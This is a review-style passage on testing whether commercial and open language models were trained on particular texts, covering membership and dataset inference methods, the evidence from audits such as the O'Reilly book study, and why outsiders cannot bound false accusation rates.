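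The amount of training data also affects detection. Duan and colleagues tested versions of Pythia saved at different points in training, always taking the members from the most recent 100 steps. Detection improved quickly at first, then slowly got worse as the model trained on more of the Pile. They argue that a model trained on little text for its size tends to fit the peculiarities of that text, and that with more data it learns patterns that also hold for other texts.

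Training improves a model's predictions on texts outside its training data (non-members) almost as much as on texts in it (members). A model can predict a non-member well because it trained on the same phrases in other documents. In Duan and colleagues' data, 32.5 percent of the seven-word sequences in an average Wikipedia non-member also appeared somewhere in the training data, and for GitHub code the figure was 76.9 percent. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) describes a range from models in which training sharply reduces the uncertainty about each member to models in which it only shifts the average loss a little. It places GPT-2 models of up to a billion weights near the second end.

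A test on a single text works better when the model has trained on that text more than once. Hayes and colleagues trained a small model once on a full dataset and got an AUC of 0.620. When they instead trained it twice on half of the data, keeping the total amount of training the same, the AUC rose to 0.744. With another model, ten passes over one dataset raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. The test should therefore work best for a famous novel that exists in many copies online, although an outsider rarely knows how often the novel appears in the developer's data.

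### A quiz with one true passage

The auditor also has to get the probabilities, but commercial interfaces return them only for the model's own output, if at all. The auditor of a closed model therefore usually has only its answers to work with.

Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DE-COP*, use a multiple-choice quiz. They have a language model write three paraphrases of a passage from a book, and the tested model must pick the original from the four versions. Because models tend to favour particular answer positions, the quiz repeats each question in all 24 possible orders, which makes 720 answers for a book with 30 passages. Guessing would give a score of 25 percent, but a model could score higher without knowing the book if it recognizes human writing. Duarte and colleagues therefore compare the result with the model's score on books published after its training ended.

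The paper's benchmark has 165 books. On the older ones, mostly bestsellers, ChatGPT picked the original passage 72 percent of the time and Claude 2.1 picked it 73 percent. The paper compares this with about 4 percent for earlier text-only methods, but that comparison overstates the improvement because those methods ask the model to continue a passage nearly word for word, which it can almost never do by guessing.

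On models that also provided probabilities, the quiz separated older from newer books with an average AUC of 0.921, compared with 0.840 for Min-K% and 0.820 for the plain loss. The last two figures are far higher than the near-random AUCs that Duan and colleagues got from the same scores. Bestsellers leave stronger traces because the web has many copies of them and quotations from them. But the older and newer books also differ in other ways, and Duarte and colleagues had no books confirmed to be in the training data. They acknowledge that blog posts and quotations may have raised the scores of popular titles.

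Duarte and colleagues gave ten people the quiz on 50 passages to check whether the paraphrases of older books were simply easier to spot. The participants got about 34 percent right and did slightly better on the newer books. This is only slightly reassuring because, as Duarte and colleagues note, some participants weren't native speakers and may have struggled with the formal English of older books, which a language model handles easily. Results also varied with the source of the paraphrases. Claude's AUC was 0.948 when an earlier Claude model had written them and 0.884 when ChatGPT had.

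Much of the quiz's strength comes from averaging hundreds of answers per book. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) adapted the quiz to single passages and tested it on 600 of them with GPT-3.5, where its identification scores were only about 58 to 63 out of 100.

### The O'Reilly books

In the best-known use of the quiz against a commercial developer, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, 2025) tested three OpenAI models on 34 technical books from O'Reilly Media, the publisher with which Tim O'Reilly is affiliated. Anyone can read the first 1,500 characters of each chapter and all of chapters one and four. The rest is for paying readers, and OpenAI had no licence for it. If a model recognized the paywalled parts, OpenAI might have trained it on text that the company had no permission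 to access.

The group cut the books into 13,962 paragraphs of about 120 words and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the paraphrases. For each book, they averaged how often the model picked the original. They then calculated an AUC by comparing books published before the model's training data ended with books published after, leaving out those from the year in between. For GPT-4o, the most capable of the three, the AUC on paid text was 0.82, meaning that in 82 percent of the possible pairs of one older and one newer book, it picked the original more often for the older book. GPT-4o Mini scored 0.56, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ended two years earlier, scored 0.54.

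A general ability to spot machine-written text can't explain the 0.82, because it would help just as much with the newer books. Changes in language over time could distort the result if they made paraphrases of older books easier to spot. Rosenblat and colleagues argue against this by pointing to GPT-4o Mini, which showed almost no effect even though its training data ended in the same month as GPT-4o's. The comparison is useful but not decisive, since a smaller model may miss a subtle clue that a larger one picks up. GPT-4o Mini may also have been trained on the same books and memorized less of them, so its low score doesn't show that OpenAI didn't use them. The result held up when the group used two other models to write the paraphrases and when they left out one book at a time.

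The main weakness of the GPT-4o result is that it rests on only 24 books, and the newer ones supplied just 1,977 of the 10,962 paragraphs. The 95 percent confidence interval for the AUC, 0.60 to 0.96, excludes guessing but is too wide to show whether the test is weak or nearly perfect. The group also found that two of the supposedly unseen books were not clean controls. If GPT-4o had trained on material from them, this would probably have lowered the AUC.

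GPT-4o recognized the paid text better than the free text, for which the AUC was 0.64 with an interval from 0.36 to 0.93. The researchers don't treat this gap as evidence that the paywall made the difference, and their own comparisons with other models did not reproduce a significant advantage for paid text. All the tested books were in LibGen, a large pirate library, so the gap could mean that OpenAI used a pirated collection. However, the researchers call their overall results preliminary and say that recognition is evidence of training but doesn't establish it. The AUC also describes the older books as a group, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI used a particular author's book.

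### Estimating probabilities from text alone

Customers who can't see a model's probabilities can estimate them by asking the same question many times. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, published in September 2026, does this one word at a time. The auditor gives the model the beginning of the disputed text, asks for the next word, and repeats the request. If the text continues with "spoons" and the model answers "spoons" in four of ten attempts, the estimated probability is 0.4.

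Ten attempts are too few to measure rare words, so the method gives partial credit for words with similar meanings. A separate model rates the similarity s between the sampled word and the true one, and each sample counts as exp((s − 1)/τ). The group used τ = 0.1 for commercial models. An exact match counts as 1. If "forks" has a similarity of 0.8 to "spoons", it counts as 0.14, and three such answers raise the estimate from 0.40 to 0.44. The auditor averages the logarithms of the word estimates over the text to approximate its average log-probability (LL).

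This estimate alone was a poor test. On 32-word passages and a Pythia model, its AUC was 0.588. The method works much better when the auditor measures the LL twice more, once with known non-members placed in front of the text and once with known members:

score = (LL after non-members − LL after members) / LL alone

Suppose a text has a log-likelihood of −4.0 alone, −4.6 after non-members and −4.0 after members. Its score is the difference between the last two values, −0.6, divided by the first, which gives 0.15. Another text with values of −4.0, −4.2 and −4.1 scores 0.025. A higher score suggests membership, because putting non-members in front of a text tends to lower a member's log-likelihood more than a non-member's. This comparison raised the AUC on Pythia to 0.848.

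On commercial models, the group set the threshold for a false positive rate of 5 percent and got the following results:

| Model | AUC | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.910 | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.782 | 36.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.663 | 22.1% |

The average true positive rate is 42 percent, which is high for a test that uses only the model's answers. But the test set was small, with 120 members and 120 non-members, and the group used seven of each as the examples to place in front. A false positive rate of 5 percent on the remaining 113 non-members amounts to five or six passages, so a few unusual ones could shift the threshold noticeably.

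The test needed about 237,000 requests per model, which cost $78 for Gemini, $241 for Claude and $267 for GPT-5. Spending more might improve the results, since raising the number of attempts per word from 10 to 100 on Pythia increased the AUC from about 0.68 to 0.84.

Correctly labeled examples would be harder to get. Swapping three of the seven members with three of the non-members lowered the AUC on Pythia to 0.487, no better than guessing. Correctly labeled examples of computer code gave 0.565, so the examples also have to resemble the disputed text. Artificial examples, which need no knowledge of the training data, gave 0.753.

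The group had no list of the training data for GPT-5, Gemini or Claude, so it could not check which texts were really members. It took the labels from WikiMIA-25, a benchmark that Yi and Li published in 2026. For audits of closed models, the paper suggests using new private documents or texts published after training ended as non-members, and older texts from sources that developers commonly use, such as Wikipedia, as members. It describes these older texts as likely members, not verified ones. Duan and colleagues had already attributed the high scores in the work behind the original WikiMIA to a difference in dates between members and non-members. If the labels in WikiMIA-25 also depend on dates, the 42 percent partly measures how well the method tells older text from newer. The seven recent passages placed in front could help it do so by showing the model what recent writing looks like.

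## Do tests on a whole collection work better?

Dataset inference pools evidence from many texts, such as thousands of a newspaper's articles or hundreds of passages from a novelist's books. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) measured the benefit on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the research institute AI2. The researchers reran a 50-billion-token stage of the model's training with chosen documents added, then compared the result with the version AI2 had released. Training on a document measurably changed the probability the model assigned to it, but verdicts on single documents were still unreliable. Pooling the evidence across closely matched documents worked much better.

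### Why pooling helps

Suppose the loss varies from one newspaper article to the next with a standard deviation of 0.50, and averages 2.50 on articles the developer used and 2.55 on comparable articles it did not use. This difference is almost useless for telling whether a single article was used. It corresponds to an AUC of about 0.53, which is what Duan and colleagues got from the plain loss on arXiv papers.

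Averages vary less than single articles do. If the auditor compares n articles of each kind, chance alone moves the difference between the two averages by about

standard error = 0.50 · √(2/n)

With 100 articles in each set, the standard error is 0.071, so a difference of 0.05 could easily be chance. With 1,000, the standard error falls to 0.022, and the same difference is more than twice that.

The same calculation applies equally to a difference that has nothing to do with training. Suppose the developer trained on none of the articles, but the comparison articles cover slightly more unusual topics, which raises their loss by 0.02. The table gives the p-values for both cases, assuming the auditor measures exactly the average difference.

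| Articles in each set | Developer used the articles (difference 0.05) | Developer used none (difference 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | less than one in a trillion | 0.002 |

With 10,000 articles, the auditor would accuse an innocent developer with apparent confidence, and adding more articles would only lower the p-value further. Such differences occurred in the OLMo experiment, where the probabilities of documents that the group had never added to the training data also shifted, by amounts that depended on the subject area.

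The formula also assumes that the texts are independent. A hundred passages from one novel share characters, places and a style, so they contain less information than passages from a hundred different novels. An auditor who ignores this will get p-values that are too low.

### Dataset inference step by step

The standard version for language models comes from *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024). In its example, a writer suspects that a developer trained on her published book, and she still has unpublished drafts of its chapters. The published text is the suspect set, and the drafts are the held-out set, which the developer can't have used. Otherwise, the two sets should differ only by chance, as if the pages had been split between them at random.

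1. The auditor randomly splits each set into two parts, A and B.
2. For every text in the A parts, the auditor computes 52 membership scores. They include the loss, Min-K%, comparisons with reference models, and comparisons with altered versions of the text, such as one with typing errors. Many of the scores overlap.
3. The auditor fits a linear regression to the A parts, with the label 0 for suspect texts and 1 for held-out texts. This gives each score a weight, so that a weighted sum separates the two sets as well as possible.
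4. The auditor applies the same weights to up to 1,000 texts in the B parts. A t-test, which compares two averages, then checks whether the suspect texts come out significantly closer to 0.

Maini and colleagues learn new weights for each collection because no single score worked on every kind of text. The test uses new texts because a regression with 52 weights can find some difference between any two sets of texts, even random samples from the same source. A chance difference usually won't recur in the B parts, but a real difference in style will, and the t-test can't distinguish it from the effect of training.

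The group repeated the procedure with ten random splits and combined the p-values as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀). This rule is cautious, since even ten p-values of 0.01 give a combined value of about 0.096, just under the group's threshold of 0.1.

They ran the test on Pythia, using texts from the Pile. The test correctly detected that the 12-billion-weight model had trained on texts from all 20 parts they tried, with p-values below 0.001 for 19 of them. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the parts, and 1,000 were enough for all. When the group compared two sets of texts that the developers had kept out of training, the lowest p-value was 0.58, so the test gave no false positives.

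No errors in 20 trials is encouraging, but it is consistent with a false positive rate as high as 14 percent. The group had also tried six ways of handling extreme scores. Three produced at least one false positive, and the group chose one of the other three.

*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) extended the approach to single documents by pooling their paragraphs, which would suit an author with one long book. But the researchers learned the weights from 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members of the training data, and an outsider has no such list for a closed model. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) describes a version for sound. Its strength also depends on the number of samples, so a musician with a dozen recordings would have a weaker test than a record company.

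*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) points out that dataset inference can detect use but cannot show non-use, so a negative result does not clear the developer. The paper proposes a separate test for non-use, which ranks the documents by a membership score in two capable models, one of them the suspect model. If the suspect model did not train on the documents, the two rankings should be similar, because both should mostly reflect how difficult the documents are.

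### When the held-out texts do not match

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested dataset inference and two related methods under conditions closer to those of a real audit. Across 25 models, the methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 evaluations, or 60 percent.

With well-matched texts from the Pile, dataset inference was right in 28 of 32 cases. Zarzecki and colleagues then tried it on OLMo 2 with benchmarks, using each benchmark's published test questions as the held-out set for its training questions. At all three model sizes they tested, dataset inference indicated that the model had trained on the training questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and DROP, a reading test. The researchers say it had not. Although the same people usually write both sets of questions, the researchers suggest that the sets differed slightly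 in difficulty, style or construction.

The method also missed real use. Seven medical models had trained on a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, but dataset inference did not detect the set in any of them.

The same problem can arise with a single author. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them, and further trained a Pythia model on 450 of them. They then ran dataset inference on two sets of the remaining posts, neither of which the model had trained on. A small text classifier could hardly tell the sets apart, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.59. Dataset inference still gave p-values of 0.002 or less, which would have led to a false accusation that the model had trained on one of the sets. Each post had its own topic and vocabulary, and the mismatch between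 the sets tended to grow as the researchers took more passages from each post. The same objection applies to unpublished drafts, which may differ from the published book by much more than chance.

### Generating the held-out set

Zhao and colleagues therefore tried to generate the held-out text with a language model. They cut the disputed documents into snippets of at most 64 tokens, shuffled them and divided them into two piles. They trained the model, called the generator, on the first pile. Then they split each snippet in the second pile in two and had the generator write a new ending for the first half. The original endings became the suspect set, and the new ones became the held-out set because the developer can't have trained on text that didn't exist yet.

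Ordinary paraphrases would not have worked. When the group had GPT-4 paraphrase the texts, a classifier could tell the paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 0.99, partly because GPT-4 used words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" much more often. For the generated endings, the AUC was only 0.52.

Even this small difference misled the standard t-test, so Zhao and colleagues added a second step. They trained one classifier to tell original from generated endings using the text alone, and another using the text together with membership scores from the suspect model. If the second does better, they attribute the improvement to the suspect model's training on the originals. This works only if the text classifier catches every difference in style that affects the membership scores. A large commercial model may well detect machine-written text in ways that a small classifier can't.

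The corrected test gave a p-value of 0.01 for blog posts that the model had trained on and 0.13 for posts that it had not. With a threshold of 0.05, it also gave the right answer for members and non-members from all 16 parts of the Pile that the group tested. In four of the 16 cases, though, the non-members had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, which would have been false positives at the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used.

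The method needs a lot of text to train a good generator. When Zarzecki and colleagues gave the method 2,000 documents from each source, roughly the size of a benchmark, the generated endings were easy to recognize. Only 12 of 32 answers were right, fewer than if the test had always answered "not used". The test got 23 right when the generator was trained on nearly all the texts from each source. A large newspaper might have enough text, but many authors would not.

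### Estimating how much of a collection was used

A developer may have used only part of a collection. In *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how much of a collection an image generator was trained on. They use a different type of generator to make a variation of each disputed image, and treat the variations as non-members. They also pass the disputed images through part of the software that made the variations, so that both sets contain similar digital traces. Then they compute membership scores for every image.

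The estimate treats the disputed images as a mixture:

scores of disputed images = π · scores of members + (1 − π) · scores of non-members

Here π is the share of the disputed images that the developer used. It can be estimated without any known members. Suppose some scores are so low that members almost never get them. If 20 percent of the artificial non-members score that low but only 8 percent of the disputed images do, then non-members make up about 8/20, or 40 percent, of the disputed images, and the developer used the other 60 percent. The paper's estimators are more elaborate versions of this idea.

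With 1,000 disputed images, the best estimator was off by about 6 percentage points on average for one model, RAR-XXL. For the only diffusion model tested (one that builds an image by gradually removing noise), even the best estimator was off by about 22 points on average. The group also left out the case in which the developer used none of the images, which they say dataset inference already covers. The experiments therefore give no false positive rate, and an artist who first needs to show that a developer used any of her images still needs a matching held-out set.

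### Fine-tuning the model and comparing its answers

All these methods need more than text-only access. *Hey, That's My Data!* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test called CatShift that uses only a model's written answers and the fine-tuning service that some companies sell.

The owner of a dataset sets some of its texts aside, gives the model the first half of each, and records the model's continuations. The owner then pays the company to fine-tune the model on other texts from the same dataset and asks for the continuations again. A similarity score shows how much each continuation has changed. The owner repeats the process with a dataset that the developer certainly did not use.

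Xiong and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on familiar text changes a model more, and more consistently, than fine-tuning on new text. Familiar text, they say, reactivates patterns from the original training, and small changes to the weights affect the model's answers to memorized text especially strongly.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two datasets by finding the largest gap between their distributions of similarity scores. If 70 percent of the answers for the disputed dataset have a similarity below 0.6, compared with 40 percent for the unused one, the gap at that point is 0.30. The test detects a gap in either direction, whatever its cause, so this method also needs an unused dataset that matches the disputed one.

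On a Pythia model with 410 million weights, CatShift distinguished datasets used in training from unused ones with an AUC of 0.979. At a p-value threshold of 0.1, it detected 15 of the 22 parts of the Pile used in training and produced no false positives. A test on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service cost about $156 per dataset. The p-value was 0.00006 for books labeled as part of the training data and 0.711 for books labeled as not part of it.

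The GPT-3.5 result includes only one comparison of each kind. The labels come from an existing benchmark, and OpenAI has not published a list that would confirm them. CatShift also works only on models that the company lets customers fine-tune. Xiong and colleagues add that it may struggle when a dataset overlaps heavily with the model's other training material, as a newspaper's articles often do.

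### Does context help or hurt?

Another approach changes only the prompt, not the model. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a model predicts a text, first alone and then with another text from the same dataset before it. If the model has never trained on that dataset, the extra text usually helps by showing it the format and vocabulary. If it has, the extra text helps little and can even disrupt the model's memory of the exact wording. The method, CoDeC, scores a dataset by the share of texts whose average log-probability falls when the context is added.

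Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, adapted this to text-only access. At a chosen position in a document, they ask the model for the next token twice, with and without context, and check both answers against the real text. The context helps if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and hurts if it does the reverse. The score is

score = hurt / (helped + hurt)

In one patent that a Pythia model had trained on, context helped at 2 positions and hurt at 11, for a score of 0.85. In a patent from 2025, context helped at 10 positions and hurt at 1, for a score of 0.09.

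Context changes the answer at only about one position in ten, so testing every token would waste most of the requests. For each document, Lau and colleagues use the openings of the three most similar documents in the dataset as context. They choose up to 16 positions where the next token completes a phrase that also occurs in the context, starting with the longest phrases. This needs about a third as many requests as choosing positions at random. With 100 documents and two requests per position, an audit takes at most 3,200 requests.

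### Results on eleven open models

The group tested 11 open models, ranging from 125 million to 14 billion weights, whose training data is public. The AUC for telling datasets used in training from unused ones averaged 0.952, compared with 0.780 for single documents, so pooling documents helped considerably.

The table compares the method with four others. For each model, the group set the threshold using only the results for the other models, aiming for a false positive rate of at most 5 percent. The dataset counts are totals across all 11 models.

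| Method | Access | AUC | Used datasets detected | Unused datasets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | Text only | 0.952 | 116 of 129 | 9 of 179 |
| Extraction | Text only | 0.732 | 51 of 129 | 8 of 168 |
| CoDeC | Probabilities | 0.961 | 110 of 129 | 9 of 179 |
| Min-K% | Probabilities | 0.599 | 16 of 129 | 10 of 179 |
| Plain loss | Probabilities | 0.585 | 21 of 129 | 11 of 179 |

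Matching CoDeC without seeing any probabilities is impressive, but Lau and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. All the unused datasets are newer than the models' training data, and many are of a different kind. The used datasets include Wikipedia, court opinions and computer code, while the unused ones include news from 2025 and mathematics contest problems. A classifier given only the texts, without access to any model, reached an AUC of 0.718, so differences between the datasets could account for part of the 0.952.

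The group tested whether the score responds to training by fine-tuning 14 models on random selections from 16 datasets. Random selection removed any link between date and use. The AUC fell to 0.858, still well above chance. Another experiment used two datasets that a text classifier could separate perfectly. When the group fine-tuned a model on both or neither, the two datasets scored nearly the same. When they fine-tuned it on only one, that dataset scored above 0.5 and the other about 0.07.

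These experiments are good evidence that training raises the score. They are weaker evidence about a commercial model, because fine-tuning on a few small datasets leaves a much stronger trace than including the same texts among trillions of tokens. In the randomized experiment, counting how often the model predicted the next token correctly without context worked better than the new score, with AUCs of up to 0.935. On the original 11 models, that count reached an AUC of only 0.791 with the same number of requests.

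The method may also be unable to distinguish a dataset from similar texts. Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on MMLU and found that the CoDeC score also rose sharply for MMLU questions they had left out. They say a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data. Zarzecki and colleagues found that CoDeC gave almost the same scores to the training and test parts of the same collection. Lau and colleagues, whose method relies on the same effect, left such comparisons out of their main tests because the two parts share so many phrases. A crime novelist whose books score high might therefore learn only that the developer had used a lot of crime fiction.

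### Results on five newer models

Lau and colleagues then tried the method through public APIs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The whole audit cost at most $133. Because the developers have not published full lists of their training data, the group used contest problems and Reddit posts from 2026 as text that was probably not in it.

A chatbot normally replies to a text instead of continuing it. To get around this, the group used prefill, a feature that lets the customer write the beginning of the model's answer. With prefill, an open model's first choice for the next token was correct at about 73 percent of positions, compared with under 2 percent when the same text was sent as a user's message.

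Prefill did not work well enough on the two Claude models. Without context, about 93 percent of their replies still sounded like an assistant's, and the correct token appeared at only about 1 percent of positions. The scores mostly reflected whether the model continued the text at all. Opus 4.5 got the highest possible score, 1.00, on a set of mathematics problems because of three changed answers in one document. Lau and colleagues do not treat any of the Claude scores as evidence.

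The other three models did continue the texts, but their scores did not clearly separate likely members from the 2026 material:

| Dataset | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Medical papers | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Contest problems from 2026 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Reddit posts from 2026 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

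DeepSeek V3 scored lower on Wikipedia, which almost every developer trains on, than on either set of 2026 texts. V4 Pro's scores differ in the expected direction, but their uncertainty ranges overlap. The comparison texts also have weaknesses. There were only 25 contest problems, and the developers of Kimi K2.6 and V4 Pro have not said when their training data ends, so it may include some of the 2026 material. Kimi's provider required some randomness in the answers, but this probably mattered less. On open models, raising the randomness from zero to well above Kimi's setting lowered the AUC for single documents only from 0.811 to 0.771.

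Lau and colleagues attribute the weak signal partly to how good the models are. Context can help only where the model would otherwise be wrong. Suppose a weak model gets 8 of 16 tokens wrong in a new text, and context corrects 5 of them. A strong model that has never trained on the text either may get only one wrong, so context can correct at most one. New and memorized texts then look alike, and the score depends on a few tokens. Zawalski and colleagues saw a related pattern when they had access to token probabilities, with the largest models generally scoring very low. Lau and colleagues suggest using harder and less common passages, on which even a strong model still makes mistakes.

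## Can an outsider know how often a test accuses wrongly?

Every test described so far will sometimes wrongly indicate that a developer used a work. To offer a result as proof, an auditor has to say how often this happens. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that nobody outside the company can know this rate when testing a commercial model for ordinary published text.

### The missing model

Their argument uses the imagined coin toss that decides whether a developer deletes the disputed text before training. Call the text x and the dataset without it D₀. The false positive rate is then

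false positive rate = probability that the test flags x in a model trained on D₀

The text x stays fixed, but the model varies because training involves chance, such as in the order of the data. To measure the rate, someone would have to train many models on D₀ and run the test for x on each. If the test flagged x in 6 of 200 models, the rate would be about 3 percent.

An outsider has neither D₀ nor the training procedure. Even someone with both would have to pay for new training runs of a very large model. Zhang, Das and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot put an upper limit on the false positive rate, because they cannot observe how the model would have behaved if the developer had left the text out.

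Auditors usually keep the one model they have and vary the text. If the test flags 10 of 1,000 texts that the developer certainly did not use, they report a false positive rate of 1 percent. This is a different quantity from the false positive rate for a particular text x, which is how often the test would flag x across models trained without it. The paper shows the difference with its example of a "bad" model. Suppose that models trained without x have a loss of 0 on x half the time and 1 the other half, depending on chance, and always have a loss of 1 on every other unused text. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 has a false positive rate of 50 percent for x, but an auditor who tries it on other unused texts will never see a false positive.

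Real models are probably less erratic, since almost no non-members got coin-flip verdicts in the retraining experiment by Hayes and colleagues. A more realistic worry is that the test flags the same text in every model. An average false accusation rate of 1 percent could come from 99 texts that the test never flags and one, perhaps full of stock phrases, that it always flags. Whoever wrote that one text would accuse the developer falsely, using a test that looks accurate. In *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zeng and colleagues also warn that a low average can hide a much higher rate for particular groups of texts.

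Zhang, Das and colleagues accept a different test that avoids the bad-model problem. Suppose an owner picks one of 100 texts at random, publishes it and keeps the other 99 private. If the model is independent of that choice, the published text has at most a 1 in 100 chance of having the lowest loss. More generally, if the auditor accuses the developer whenever the published text is among the k lowest of N, then

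false positive rate ≤ k / N

The owner doesn't need to know anything about the training data. But the choice must be random, and publishing this text instead of another must not have changed what else the developer collected. Random marks planted in advance can meet both conditions. The paper also accepts long verbatim recitation as proof, since a model is very unlikely to produce it by chance. For ordinary published works, researchers have tried to find comparison texts in three other ways.

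### Comparing with later texts

The easiest non-members to find are texts published after the model's training data ends, but these differ from earlier texts in subject, vocabulary and style. A model whose data ends in 2024 may predict a newspaper's 2026 articles less accurately than older ones because the later articles mention new people and events, even if it never trained on that newspaper.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) measured how much such differences matter. They took eight collections of supposed members and non-members that other researchers had used to evaluate membership tests, and tried to separate the two groups without querying any model. Their "blind" methods used dates in the text, word counts, or words and characters that were much more common among the members.

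| Collection | Measure | Best published test | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers and one later month | True positives at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, two neighbouring months | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
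| LAION-MI (image captions) | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

WikiMIA takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. Das and colleagues first classified a passage as a member if every date in it was earlier than 2023. This identified 52.3 percent of the members at a false positive rate of 5 percent, more than the best published test did, and a classifier that only counted words identified 94.7 percent.

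Some of the collections were designed to avoid such differences but still had them. The Gutenberg collection contains only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but the website added the members before February 2019 and the non-members after. In between, it changed a link in the notice at the front of each book to end in ".html" instead of ".htm". In LAION-MI, the non-members' captions had been translated into English by software that never produced certain characters found in some of the members' captions.

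Unlike many membership tests, the blind classifiers learned from labelled examples in the same collection, usually 80 percent of it. When Das and colleagues split BookMIA so that no author appeared in both the learning and the testing part, the blind classifier's AUC fell to 0.803, below the published test's 0.880. Without the formatting clues, the true positive rate on the Gutenberg books fell to 16.6 percent, slightly below the published result. The published tests may therefore have detected some real traces of training. But a high score on such a collection can't show how much of the score comes from training and how much from the dates.

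### Comparing with texts from either side of the cutoff

To reduce the difference in dates, an auditor can compare works from the last month before the cutoff with works from the first month after it. A group led by Matthieu Meeus did this for the OpenLLaMA model, using arXiv papers from February and March 2023.

Even one month makes some difference. Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely as the February papers to mention GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month. But an accusation depends on identifying the February papers, and the date difference helped much less with that. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, looking for a few telling words identified 2.7 percent of the February papers, and the best membership test identified 2.5 percent. Removing most of the date difference had also removed most of the test's apparent success.

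Zhang, Das and colleagues also point out that the comparison works only for material published shortly before the cutoff, so a novelist whose book came out ten years earlier can't use it. They add that the auditor has to trust the cutoff date. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its training data is newer than the official date, and any supposed non-members among that data would spoil the comparison.

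The stated cutoff gives the date of the newest material, but a developer may have collected some sources much earlier. Suppose the cutoff is April 2023 and the developer last copied a newspaper's site in 2022. The newspaper would test its April articles, none of which the developer used, and might find nothing even if the model had trained on ten years of its older articles. Recent articles are also harder to detect because other websites have had less time to copy them.

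### Comparing with unpublished drafts

Maini and colleagues proposed unpublished drafts as the held-out set for dataset inference. This avoids the cutoff problem, since a writer can keep drafts from any year. But the published version of an article is usually more complete and polished than its drafts, and that alone may make it easier for a model to predict.

Even random selection may not solve this problem, since tests on one blogger's shuffled posts still produced false accusations. Zhao and colleagues add that a dishonest claimant could exploit this weakness by supplying held-out texts that differ from the published ones.

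Zhang, Das and colleagues raise an objection that would apply even to perfectly matched drafts. They imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random from a list. The first book could then just as easily have been *Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone*, since the paper says that Leo and Osborne are as common as Harry and Potter according to British statistics. The two versions would be identical except for the name, and chance alone would have decided which one the publisher printed.

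Suppose a developer removes every excerpt from the Harry Potter books before training. The model still trains on Wikipedia pages, reviews, news reports and fan writing about Harry Potter, and learns that "Harry" is often followed by "Potter" and that both appear near "Hogwarts". It learns nothing comparable about Leo Osborne, so when the auditor compares the two versions of the book, the model will very probably give the published one a lower loss. If the auditor used 99 alternative names instead of one, "Harry Potter" could still have the lowest loss of the 100. The auditor would then report a false positive rate of at most 1 percent and accuse a developer who had not used the book.

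The k/N formula fails here because the choice of name influenced the rest of the web. To calculate the real false positive rate, someone would have to replace Harry Potter with Leo Osborne in every review, article and fan story, and undo subtler effects, such as any change in how many parents name a son Harry. They would then have to retrain the model and repeat all of this for every other name on the list.

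The example is a thought experiment, and few works have been as influential as Harry Potter. Publishing a technical report that hardly anyone quoted would have little effect, so withheld sections of the same report could be a reasonable comparison. The objection is strongest for famous books, which are also the books that membership tests detect best.

### When the model has seen something similar

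Similar works can cause a false accusation, just as reviews and quotations can. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* showed this in an experiment with OLMo 2. Most of the text the researchers added to the training data came from arXiv papers. For arXiv papers they had not added, the average log-probability per token was 0.0421 higher in the retrained model than in AI2's release. Training on a particular paper raised that paper's average by only another 0.0232. An auditor without unused arXiv papers for comparison would have mistaken the 0.0421 increase for evidence of use.

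Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, describe how a defendant could use this weakness in a trial. An auditor presents a list of images that a company allegedly trained on, and shows the judge that the test has a low false positive rate on a large dataset. The company then presents images that closely resemble those on the list but that everyone agrees it did not train on. If the test flags many of these too, the judge has reason to dismiss the evidence.

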